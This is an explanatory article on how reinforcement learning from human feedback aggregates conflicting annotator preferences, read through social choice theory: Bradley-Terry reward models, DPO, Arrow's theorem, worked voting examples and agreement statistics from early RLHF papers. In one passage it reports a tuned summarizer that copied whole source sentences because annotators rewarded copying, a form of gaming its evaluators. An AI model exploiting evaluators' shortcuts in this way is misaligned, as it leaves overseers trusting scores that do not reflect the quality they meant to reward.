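# Social choice theory and the aggregation of preferences in reinforcement learning from human feedback

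## How human comparisons become a reward, and what social choice theory studies

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to maximize a score learned from human judgments of its outputs. Developers mostly apply it to large language models that have already learned to predict text, to make their answers more helpful, safer or better in style. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how the preferences of many individuals can be combined into one collective decision, and voting is its best-known subject. It is relevant to RLHF because the people who compare a model's answers often disagree, and one step of training merges their conflicting choices into a single score.

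RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022, and is now one of several methods developers use to train a model after pretraining. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places it beside instruction tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the result. RLHF is for tasks where no program can do so. Lambert's example is a pair of short poems about an optimistic goldfish. Neither poem is correct or incorrect, so a developer can only find out which one people like better.

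### From comparisons to a policy

Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. They sample two answers to a prompt from the model and show them to a human annotator, who picks the better one. Some interfaces collect more detail. Lambert describes an early one at the AI company Anthropic with an eight-point scale running from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. Anthropic's researchers reduced these ratings to binary labels before training, which is common practice.

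The collected comparisons form a list of triples, none of which identifies the annotator. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) write each triple as $(x, y_w, y_l)$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the answer the annotator preferred and $y_l$ is the one the annotator rejected.

Developers then fit a reward model to the list. A reward model is a function that gives each answer to a prompt a number, and to connect numbers with choices it needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model:

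$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The left side is the probability that an annotator prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ for prompt $x$. The reward of answer $y$ is $r(x,y)$, and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Two answers with equal rewards each win half of their comparisons. An answer whose reward is one point higher wins about 73 percent of the time, and one whose reward is two points higher wins about 88 percent. The probabilities depend only on the difference between rewards, so adding the same constant to every answer's reward for a prompt doesn't change them, and a reward of 3 has meaning only relative to the rewards of other answers to that prompt.

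In practice the reward model $r_\phi$ is usually a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs one number, and $\phi$ stands for its adjustable parameters. Developers choose $\phi$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing the logistic loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

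Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of triples and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. A triple adds about 0.13 to the sum being averaged if the preferred answer's reward is two points higher than the other's, and about 2.13 if it is two points lower. In the second case, the fitting procedure adjusts the rewards to reduce the triple's contribution.

The formula has no term for disagreement between people. Suppose that 70 of 100 annotators prefer $y_1$ and 30 prefer $y_2$. If the two rewards can take any values, the loss is lowest when the logistic function of the reward gap equals 0.7, which makes the gap $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. The fit would be the same if all 100 annotators preferred $y_1$ but each chose the wrong response 30 percent of the time. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) points out that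 RLHF methods assume a true reward function that human preferences reflect up to noise, so in this example they would treat the 30 annotators' preference for $y_2$ as noise.

The last stage changes the language model itself. Researchers call it a policy at this point, meaning a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The training loop samples answers from the current policy, scores them with the reward model and adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. The objective has two parts:

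$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The policy being trained is $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the frozen model from which training started. In this formula $\mathcal{D}$ supplies only the prompts. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over answers drawn from the new policy. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they differ more. The positive number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for this divergence. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-reward answers.

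The objective has an exact solution, at least on paper:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The solution makes it easy to see what happens to the 30 dissenters. Take a starting model that gives either of the two answers half of the time. With $\beta = 1$, the reward gap of 0.85 produces a policy that gives the majority's answer 70 percent of the time, so the output mirrors the split among annotators. With $\beta = 0.1$, the minority's answer turns up about once in 4,800 replies. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of the field, warn for this reason that errors which look minor in the reward can become large in the policy. (They write the price of drifting as $1/\beta$, so a large $\beta$ in their formulas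 means a weak penalty.)

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues solved the equation above for the reward, which gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi^*(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big) + \beta \log Z(x)$, and put this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula. Since only reward gaps count there, the awkward term $Z(x)$ cancels. The result is a loss that developers can minimize directly on the language model:

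$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big(s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big)\Big]$$

The average again runs over the triples, and $s_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is how much training has raised the log-probability of answer $y$. DPO takes less compute and is simpler to run, and many open models have used it. But it does not avoid the disagreement, because it uses the same triples, makes the same Bradley-Terry assumption, and still contains the reward, expressed as a ratio of probabilities.

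### Voters, alternatives and axioms

Social choice theory studies how to make collective decisions when people disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces the field to two 18th-century French scholars, Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda, and its modern form to the 20th-century work of Kenneth Arrow, Amartya Sen and Duncan Black. In the basic setup, each voter ranks a set of alternatives from best to worst. The list of all voters' rankings is called a profile. An aggregation rule takes a profile and returns a collective ranking, a single choice, or a probability distribution over choices.

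In RLHF the annotators are the voters, but it is less obvious what the alternatives are. Conitzer and colleagues consider several possibilities, including the handful of answers an annotator sees, all possible answers to a prompt, probability distributions over answers, and all possible settings of the model's parameters, which they dismiss as intractable. Most work on the subject treats answers to one fixed prompt as the alternatives. Even then, RLHF only loosely resembles an election. Halpern and colleagues stress that the set of possible answers is practically unlimited and that each annotator compares very few of them, so the reward model has to generalize to unseen answers, unseen prompts and people who were not consulted.

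The natural way to combine rankings is to let the majority decide between each pair of alternatives. An alternative that beats every other one is called a Condorcet winner, but Condorcet showed in 1785 that there may not be one. Suppose one voter ranks three alternatives ABC, another BCA and a third CAB. Two of the three voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so every alternative loses to another. This loop of majority preferences is called a Condorcet cycle.

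Borda had proposed a points system. With three alternatives, each voter gives 2 points to the best, 1 to the middle one and 0 to the worst, and the totals determine the ranking. Equivalently, the Borda count scores an option by how often voters prefer it to each other option, averaged over those opponents. This definition also works for language models, where the opponents are other sampled answers. The Copeland rule instead ranks options by how many head-to-head majority contests they win, so winning by one vote counts as much as winning by a landslide.

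Borda's and Condorcet's methods can choose different winners even without a cycle. If three voters rank ABC and two rank BCA, then A beats both rivals by 3 to 2 and is the Condorcet winner, but B wins the Borda count with 7 points to A's 6 and C's 2. A majority prefers A, while no voter ranks B last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* discusses a larger example of the same kind, finds good arguments for electing either candidate, and traces the debate back to Borda and Condorcet.

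Arrow changed the method of the subject around 1950. Earlier writers had taken particular rules and studied how they behave. He wrote down the properties that an aggregation rule might have to satisfy, now usually called axioms, and asked which rules satisfy them. In the modern form given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), there are five:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule returns a result for every possible profile. With ties allowed, three voters and three alternatives already make 2,197 profiles.
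- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto, or unanimity: if every voter strictly prefers one alternative to another, so does the collective ranking.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no voter whose strict preferences the collective ranking follows in every profile, whatever the others want.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective order of two alternatives depends only on how each voter ranks those two against each other, and not on where anyone places a third.

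Arrow's theorem shows that no aggregation rule satisfies all five conditions when there are more than two alternatives. Majority voting on each pair satisfies unanimity and independence, but it does not always produce a ranking, as Condorcet's three-voter example shows. Borda count always produces a ranking but violates independence.

Arrow's conditions are called axioms, but he regarded them as value judgments and accepted that a good rule need not always meet every one. Much of the later literature asks which to relax. Conitzer and colleagues take the general lesson to be that independence has to be relaxed, since relaxing the other conditions leads to dictators, small ruling groups or voters with a veto. Losing independence may matter more in RLHF than in an election, because the third alternative is whatever else the language model happened to generate, rather than a fixed candidate whom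 everyone can see.

Arrow also left out how strongly people feel and used only their rankings, because he saw no meaningful way to add one person's utility to another's. Binary preference labels likewise provide no more than ranking information about any single annotator.

### One profile, three rankings

An example from Conitzer and colleagues shows most clearly how much the result depends on the choice of rule. In it, 23 voters rank three alternatives, A, B and C, which can be read as 23 annotators ranking three answers to the same prompt.

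| Number of voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

Borda count gives C 25 points, B 24 and A 20, so the collective ranking is C, B, A. Instant runoff, which eliminates the alternative with the fewest first places and then counts again, produces the reverse ranking, A, B, C. A has 8 first places, B has 9 and C has 6, so C is eliminated. Four of C's supporters move to A and two to B, and A wins by 12 to 11.

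The head-to-head contests form a cycle. A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. There is no Condorcet winner, and under the Copeland rule the three tie with one victory each. The ranked pairs rule accepts majority results from the widest margin to the narrowest, skipping any that would complete a cycle. It accepts C over A, then B over C, skips A's one-vote win over B, and produces the ranking B, C, A. Three established rules have now put three different answers first using the same annotator preferences.

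The profile also shows how the Borda count violates independence. If the nine voters who rank BCA switch to BAC, C's Borda total falls from 25 to 16 while B's stays at 24. B now ranks above C, although none of the 23 voters has changed their preference between the two.

If each of the 23 annotators labels all three pairs, the dataset has 69 comparisons, which include the cycle. Rewards are numbers, so they cannot form a cycle. If A scores above B and B above C, then A scores above C, even though 15 of the 23 annotators prefer C to A. A fitted reward model will therefore break the cycle somewhere, and the policy will move towards the answer with the highest reward.

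A reward model fitted to anonymous comparisons cannot be applying instant runoff, because the dataset records only head-to-head tallies and instant runoff needs more information than that. Suppose that two of the ACB voters change to ABC and two of the BCA voters change to CBA. All three tallies stay the same, but B now has the fewest first places, and after B is eliminated, C beats A. Borda count, the Copeland rule and ranked pairs need only the tallies, but they disagree on this profile. A developer who minimizes the logistic loss has not knowingly chosen any of these rules, but the fitted rewards still put the three answers in some order, which leaves the question of which rule the reward model applies.

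## How early preference learning handled disagreement among annotators

The researchers who developed RLHF between 2017 and 2022 assumed that a person's goal can be expressed as a reward, which the person's choices reveal with some error. They did not present the reward model as a voting rule. They knew annotators disagreed, and from 2019 they measured how often. Mostly they responded by selecting and training annotators for agreement, collecting one label for most comparisons, and fitting a single reward to all the labels.

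### A single human overseer

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and agents that played Atari games. An annotator watched two clips of one to two seconds each and chose the better one, declared a tie or answered "can't tell". Contractors supplied most of the labels, with 700 comparisons for a typical robotics task and 5,500 for a game. Several contractors could label the same training run, but Christiano and colleagues describe the method with only one "human overseer". They report neither how many contractors they hired nor how often the contractors agreed.

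The instructions left contractors little room to apply their own preferences. Contractors had to select the clip "in which better things happen", and the instructions defined "better" for each task. For the hopping robot, the main criterion was movement of its center to the right, with height used only to break ties. The racing game Enduro had two sets of instructions, one rewarding a player for passing other cars and one for staying level with them.

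To turn choices into rewards, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model with one addition. They assumed that an annotator answers at random 10 percent of the time, so the predicted probability of choosing the first clip is

$$\hat{P} = 0.9\,\sigma(\Delta) + 0.05$$

where $\Delta$ is the total reward of the first clip minus that of the second. Their reason was that people make mistakes at a constant rate, even when one clip is far better than the other. The addition limits how much one deviant label can matter. If the rewards differ by 6 points and an annotator picks the lower clip, that label adds about 6.0 to the plain logistic loss but only about 2.95 to the modified one. A tie counted as half a vote for each clip, and the researchers discarded every "can't tell". When two contractors contradicted each other, both labels stayed in the data and pulled the two rewards together.

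Christiano and colleagues could reasonably treat inconsistency between contractors as error in the standard games and robotics tasks, because these tasks came with a score. The researchers hid the score from the learning system and used it afterwards to check the result. On most of the games, human labels worked about as well as, or slightly worse than, the same number of computer-generated labels that followed the true score. They often did about as well as a computer-generated set 40 percent smaller. The researchers list human error and inconsistency between contractors among the possible causes of the shortfall.

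The assumption of one true reward persisted even after preference learning moved beyond the tasks that justified it. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes the method's aim as learning "the latent human reward function". *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for this kind of learning, interprets the 2017 model as a "stochastic teacher" whose choices follow Bradley-Terry, and warns that ignoring a teacher's irrationality or systematic bias could lead to poor inferences about preferences. This warning covers a teacher who is consistently wrong, but not two teachers who want different things.

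### Agreement as quality control

Disagreement became harder to ignore once researchers applied the method to language. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue stories in a happy or vividly descriptive style and to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. Annotators from the labeling company Scale AI saw four outputs at a time and picked the best. The reward model extended Bradley-Terry to four options, so the chance of choosing an output was its $e^{r}$ divided by the sum of $e^{r}$ for all four. The published formula lacks the 2017 term for random answers.

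Most queries went to one annotator, but Ziegler and colleagues sent 5 percent of them to five different people. For two tasks they later sampled 100 of these repeated queries and had two of the paper's own authors answer each. Pairs of annotators picked the same output 38 percent of the time for happy continuations and 46 percent for Reddit summaries, while pairs of authors agreed 62 and 61 percent of the time. Random choice would give 25 percent. (The body of the paper reports 38 and 46 percent as agreement between authors and annotators, but the detailed table in the appendix gives 44 and 38 percent for those pairs.)

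Ziegler and colleagues thought carelessness explained only some of the disagreement. They observed that their queries had no unambiguous right answer, especially when the outputs were similar, and that even people who understood the task the same way disagreed. One summary can be accurate but incomplete and another complete but repetitive, so an annotator choosing between them has to decide which fault is worse. They put "noise" in quotation marks and doubted that averaging more labels would remove all the practical difficulties. They suggested asking annotators to describe a problem with a summary instead, since two people who disagreed about the worst problem might still accept that the other had found a real one.

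Quality control in the same project worked against such differences of emphasis. Scale AI collected benchmark questions on which several trusted annotators agreed, mixed them with the real queries, and filtered out freelancers who did poorly on the benchmark questions. A freelancer who consistently weighed brevity against completeness in an unusual way could fail this test, as could one who clicked at random.

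Even when the remaining annotators agreed, they were not necessarily judging what the researchers wanted them to judge. The tuned summarizer copied whole sentences from its source in 71 percent of cases for Reddit posts and 98 percent for news. In majority votes of three annotators, its Reddit summaries beat those written by humans 96 percent of the time, and a program that copied the first three sentences did just as well. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the annotators were evaluating something other than the intended quality, perhaps because checking for copied text is a quick way to check accuracy.

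In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) tried to get annotators to agree with the researchers. They defined the task as producing summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments", and said they hired annotators because they could not make enough comparisons themselves. They recruited through the freelancing platform Upwork and two labeling companies, Scale and Lionbridge. They do not state how many annotators they hired, though 21 answered a voluntary survey. New recruits went through paid training that showed them which summaries the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept only those who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough. They then answered annotators' questions in a shared chat room, showed them cases of disagreement, and fired the lowest performers.

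The resulting dataset has 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries. Annotators recorded their choices on a nine-point confidence scale, but the reward model was trained only on which summary they preferred, using the ordinary logistic loss. Most comparisons went to a single annotator, but 10 to 20 percent of each person's questions came from a shared pool used for calibration.

OpenAI kept most of this procedure when it moved from summaries to general instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 tuned with labels from about 40 contractors hired through Upwork and Scale AI. The researchers screened candidates partly by how closely they agreed with the researchers when ranking answers and flagging sensitive text. Contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and the researchers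 split each ranking into all its pairs, which gives 6 comparisons for four answers and 36 for nine. To save money, they had most comparisons labeled by only one contractor each.

Most InstructGPT prompts had only one voter, the annotator who ranked the answers. Annotators who would have disagreed rarely ranked answers to the same prompt, so their preferences were combined only by training one reward model on the rankings from all the prompts.

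The raw agreement rates in these three papers are not directly comparable, because random choices agree more often with two options than with four. The last column below corrects for this by giving each group's agreement above chance as a share of the maximum possible above chance.

| Task | Who was compared | Agreement | Random choice | Share of distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy continuations (Ziegler and colleagues) | Annotators | 38% | 25% | 17% |
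| Happy continuations | Authors | 62% | 25% | 49% |
| Reddit summaries (Ziegler and colleagues) | Annotators | 46% | 25% | 28% |
| Reddit summaries | Authors | 61% | 25% | 48% |
| Reddit summaries (Stiennon and colleagues) | Annotators | 72% | 50% | 44% |
| Reddit summaries | Researchers | 73% | 50% | 46% |
| General instructions (Ouyang and colleagues) | Training annotators | 72.6% | 50% | 45% |
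| General instructions | Annotators outside the training group | 77.3% | 50% | 55% |

Between 2019 and 2020, annotators' agreement on Reddit summaries rose from 28 to 44 percent of the distance between chance and perfect agreement, while researchers' agreement stayed about the same. Closer training is a likely reason for the annotators' improvement, though the models and the summaries had also changed. The researchers' figures may be more informative, since they knew the task well, had written the guidelines and still disagreed on about a quarter of two-way comparisons.

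Anthropic's early work instead collected comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness separately. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used crowdworkers' comparisons to train an assistant and updated its reward model about once a week with fresh labels. According to *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, a crowdworker saw two responses and labeled the more helpful one or the more harmless one, depending on the task. For harmlessness, Anthropic also asked workers to write prompts likely to provoke harmful responses.

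Asking about helpfulness and harmlessness separately spares annotators from deciding how much helpfulness to give up for harmlessness. The developers made that decision instead, by training one model on the helpfulness labels alone and another on both sets. Bai and colleagues analyzed how the two objectives conflict, but that is a separate problem from conflict between people, since two crowdworkers can disagree about which of two responses is more harmful.

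### Whose preferences InstructGPT follows

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure aligns the model to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their annotators and themselves, and not to human values in any broader sense. The annotators were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. The researchers influenced the result by writing the instructions and settling edge cases in a chat room. OpenAI's customers also influenced it because they supplied most of the prompts, and many of them had come off a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees.

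"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" (2022) treated disagreement as a problem for the objective itself. It noted that with several labels per comparison, developers could find the cases where a single model is unlikely to suit everyone. In such cases, "aligning to the average labeler preference may not be desirable". For example, when text disproportionately affects a minority group, developers might want to give more weight to annotators from that group. The paper considered it impossible to train one system that matches everyone's preferences at once, and suggested models that could adapt to different groups.

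This is already close to a question of social choice, but Ouyang and colleagues did not treat it as one. They did test whether their reward model had learned the habits of particular contractors. They split the annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of annotators in their training groups 72.4 percent of the time and those of the remaining group 69.6 percent of the time. The drop of under three points indicates that the contractors shared most of the preferences a reward model can learn. But they had all passed the same screening test and followed the same instructions, so the result is much weaker evidence about the public.

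### Judgments and preferences

Whether it was a mistake to treat disagreement as noise depends on what a label records. If two people disagree about whether a summary contains a false statement, their judgments conflict and at least one of them is wrong, but if they disagree about whether a joke is funny, they have different preferences and neither has to be wrong. The dataset may record both kinds of disagreement in the same way, as clicks on one of two answers.

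The best defence of the early papers is that their labels were judgments rather than votes, so a label based on a misreading did not need to be given weight. Annotators worked from written guidelines, took tests and asked about unclear cases, much like examiners marking essays to a common standard. Some evidence from Stiennon and colleagues is consistent with this view. Researchers agreed with each other about 65 percent of the time on the hardest comparisons and 80 percent on the easiest, but about 95 percent of the time in cases they had discussed. Discussion tends to remove mistakes and misunderstandings, but it can also produce conformity, particularly among colleagues who are drafting the rules together.

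The defence still falls within social choice theory, which has studied voting as a way of finding the truth since the 18th century. Condorcet's jury theorem applies when a group chooses between two options, one of which is correct. If each member independently picks the correct option with the same probability, above one half, a majority is more likely to be right than a single member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

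InstructGPT's agreement rate gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose that every comparison has a correct answer and that each annotator finds it with probability $p$. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.726$$

which makes $p$ about 0.84. The majority of three such annotators would be right about 93 percent of the time, and the majority of five about 97 percent. On the judgment view, then, collecting one label per comparison has a price: about one label in six is wrong. It may still be a sensible choice, since three labels on one comparison cost as much as single labels on three different ones, and the reward model can average out some errors across similar prompts.

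Annotators could also agree 72.6 percent of the time if they were unanimous on 45 percent of comparisons and evenly divided on the other 55 percent. More than half of the labels would then depend on which contractor received the prompt, and taking a majority vote would not help.

For summaries, data from Stiennon and colleagues help to choose between these explanations. Where enough annotators had answered the same question, replacing one annotator's label with the most common of three raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 percent. If annotators and researchers are equally reliable and err independently, agreement should rise to about 78 percent. If people are unanimous on some comparisons and evenly divided on the rest, it should not rise at all. The observed 77 percent is close to the first prediction, so most disagreements about summaries were probably not even splits.

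But this does not show that the minority was mistaken. If, for every pair of summaries, about 83 percent of people, researchers included, simply liked one better and 17 percent liked the other, the arithmetic and the predicted rise would be the same. Repeated labels can reveal that a majority exists, but determining whether the minority made an error requires further information, such as their reasons, or whether the same people dissent on the same kinds of prompt.

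Even if there is a correct answer, someone has to choose a rule for finding it. In *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (2005), Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm supposed that one option is truly best and that each voter's ranking is an independent, imperfect observation of which one it is. For a given pattern of errors, one can calculate which option is most likely to be best, and this calculation is itself a voting rule. Conitzer and Sandholm asked which familiar rules can be derived this way.

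Borda count selects the option most likely to be best if voters make errors in a particular pattern. Suppose there are three options, and a voter puts the truly best one first with probability 4/7, second with probability 2/7 and last with probability 1/7, ordering the other two at random. Each step up the ballot doubles the probability and adds one Borda point, so multiplying the probabilities of all the ballots gives each option a likelihood proportional to 2 raised to its Borda score. In the earlier example with 23 annotators, C finished one point ahead of B and five ahead of A. Under this pattern of errors, C is therefore twice as likely as B to be the best answer and 32 times as likely as A.

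The Copeland rule and ranked pairs cannot be justified as maximum likelihood estimates when votes are independent. If C is the most likely best answer given one group's votes, and also given another group's, it must be the most likely given all the votes, because the likelihoods multiply. Both rules can choose C in each group but a different answer when the groups are combined. Someone who believes that annotators are reporting a fact therefore has a reason to prefer some voting rules to others, depending on the kinds of errors annotators make. The Bradley-Terry model also makes an assumption about these errors, and the early papers adopted it without testing it against other error patterns.

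All these results assume that annotators' errors are independent, which the experience of 2019 calls into question. If many annotators reward copying because it is quick to check, a hundred of them will reward it more reliably than three, so adding annotators makes the wrong result more certain. Stiennon and colleagues dealt with this through training and feedback, which can correct a shared habit that averaging cannot. But training can also pass the researchers' own errors on to all the annotators, and their high agreement would then look like a sign of good data.

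Guidelines seldom settle everything. Those for the Reddit summaries listed six qualities, from capturing the essence of the post to matching its style, and gave more weight to the ones near the top, but they gave no hard and fast rules for trading one off against another. For InstructGPT, the researchers prioritized helpfulness to the user when contractors labeled training data, even for potentially harmful requests. For the final evaluations, they told contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. An answer that competently carries out a harmful request could therefore win under the first instruction and lose under the second. Contractors could be right or wrong about what the guidelines required, but the priorities themselves were a choice the researchers had made.

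Such cases were a minority of InstructGPT's data. Among the prompts used to train its reward model, contractors marked about 8 percent as asking for opinionated content, 7 percent as containing sensitive content and 1 percent as asking for a moral judgment, though they did not check every prompt for every category. Treating disagreement as error was a reasonable approximation for short video clips and, to a large extent, for summaries, but a weaker one for a general assistant. Stiennon and colleagues had anticipated this in 2020, writing that researchers' labels were probably not an appropriate gold standard for tasks where people disagree about what the model should do. They recommended hiring annotators from the groups that the technology would affect.

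### When disagreement follows a pattern

If disagreement were only error, it should depend little on the content of the answers, beyond how hard they are to tell apart. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several people had labeled each comparison, and sorted the sources of disagreement into ten categories. These fall into four broad classes: underspecified prompts, differences in response style, refusals to answer, and annotation errors.

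The early papers treated disagreement among annotators as noise from labeling errors, but Zhang and colleagues found that most disagreements had other causes. An ambiguous prompt can have two good answers for different purposes. One reader wants a long, formatted explanation and another wants a paragraph. When a model declines a request, some annotators see proper caution and others see a failure to help. More careful labeling would not make these people agree unless a guideline told them which preference to record.

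Zhang and colleagues also found that standard Bradley-Terry reward models failed to distinguish comparisons on which annotators were unanimous from those on which a majority had outvoted a substantial minority. In theory, a divided group should produce a smaller reward gap, as in the 70-to-30 example earlier. But a model trained mostly on one label per prompt has to infer the division from patterns across many prompts, and these models did not do so reliably. Language models used as judges had a similar fault and consistently named a winner when people were divided.

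The one-label datasets are of little use for studying whether disagreement depends on who the annotators are. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) built *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* to link each rating to a person. They recruited 1,500 participants from 75 countries, including samples designed to represent the populations of the United Kingdom and the United States, and collected 8,011 live conversations with 21 language models. Participants described themselves and their preferences in a survey and then rated competing responses on a scale from 1 to 100. The researchers steered some conversations towards values and controversial subjects, where they expected people to differ.

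PRISM showed that the choice of participants affects which models a developer would conclude people prefer. This is difficult to reconcile with the idea that any competent group of annotators would give the same judgments apart from random error. However, PRISM cannot show exactly how much of the variation comes from values. Participants wrote their own prompts, so two people who rated a model differently had usually seen different answers, and the model may have done better on one person's subject than on the other's. PRISM also deliberately focused on controversial subjects, which makes disagreement more common than in the everyday requests in InstructGPT's training data.

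## Why social choice theory arrived late

OpenAI researchers measured disagreement among their annotators as early as 2019, but almost nobody analyzed the merging of annotators' labels as a voting rule until late 2023. The mathematics for this already existed, some of it nearly a century old. Meanwhile, a small group of computer scientists was using voting theory to turn human comparisons into decisions about self-driving cars, kidney allocation and donated food.

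### A theorem about tournaments

Halpern and colleagues trace the link between the Bradley-Terry model and Borda count to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo on calculating the results of tournaments. Zermelo gave each player a strength and looked for the strengths that made the observed results most probable. With these strengths, each player's predicted number of wins equals the actual number. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry found this result independently in 1952, as did Lester Ford in 1957. Henry Daniels restated it in 1969, and Thomas Jech in 1983 in an article subtitled "A Mathematician's Guide to Popular Sports".

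A player's total wins resemble a Borda score, since both count victories over all opponents. But these authors all assumed that the true winning probabilities follow the Bradley-Terry model, and a divided group's preferences may not. In 2009, eight years before Christiano and colleagues trained their simulated robots, Lowell Bruce Anderson and three colleagues published "Relationships Between Borda Voting and Zermelo Ranking" in *Social Choice and Welfare*. They stated the result in nearly its present form, which is that Bradley-Terry fitting ranks the options in Borda order if people have compared every pair equally often. Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell restated the result for RLHF in 2023.

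### Voting on cars, kidneys and food

Joshua Greene and colleagues in 2016, and Vincent Conitzer and colleagues in 2017, proposed that machines could make ethical decisions using computational social choice, the branch of computer science that studies algorithms for voting and other collective decisions. Conitzer's group suggested building models of several people's moral values and combining their outputs by vote. They argued that the result might be morally better than any one person's judgment because individual mistakes would cancel out.

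Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built such a system for a self-driving car whose brakes fail. Their data came from Moral Machine, a website where visitors choose the less bad of two accidents. It had collected 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people, or about 14 each. The researchers fitted a preference model to each person, then combined the models into one summary of society's preferences. In a real dilemma, a voting rule would use the summary to choose among the available outcomes. The models described each outcome by features such as the number and age of the victims, so the system could also rank accidents that nobody had compared.

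Noothigattu and colleagues then proved that the choice of voting rule hardly matters in their system. Suppose the summary gives each outcome an average utility, and each voter's own utility is this average plus random variation that is independent and equally large for every outcome. Then the outcome with the highest average utility wins, though perhaps in a tie, under any voting rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike and never makes an option do worse because a voter ranked it higher. Borda count and the Copeland rule both meet these conditions. The proof relies on the fact that a ranking with the better of two outcomes above the worse is at least as common as the same ranking with the two swapped.

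This agreement among voting rules depends on first combining the voters into a model with one average utility per option. In the earlier example with 23 annotators, Borda count and ranked pairs chose different winners, but those ballots contained a majority cycle. Such a model cannot reproduce a cycle, so it removes that conflict before any voting takes place. A reward model makes the same simplification. A machine-learning researcher who read this theorem in 2018 could reasonably have concluded that the main problem was to fit the model well, and that voting theory had little to add afterwards.

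Rachel Freedman, Conitzer and colleagues worked on kidney exchange, where an algorithm matches patients with donors. They asked 289 workers on the online platform Mechanical Turk to compare eight simplified types of patient, and fitted a single Bradley-Terry model to all the answers. The algorithm used the resulting weights to break ties between plans that matched the same number of patients. Noothigattu and colleagues objected to treating these weights as measures of social benefit. They pointed out that if people choose a young patient over an old one 90 percent of the time, society does not necessarily gain nine times as much from treating the young patient.

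Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) kept people's preferences separate for longer in *WeBuildAI*. They worked with a nonprofit that rescues surplus food and must decide which organization receives each donation. Stakeholders compared pairs of possible recipients, and the researchers fitted a model to each stakeholder's answers. For each new donation, the models ranked the possible recipients, and Borda count combined the rankings. Participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs, and the researchers concluded that taking part had improved procedural fairness.

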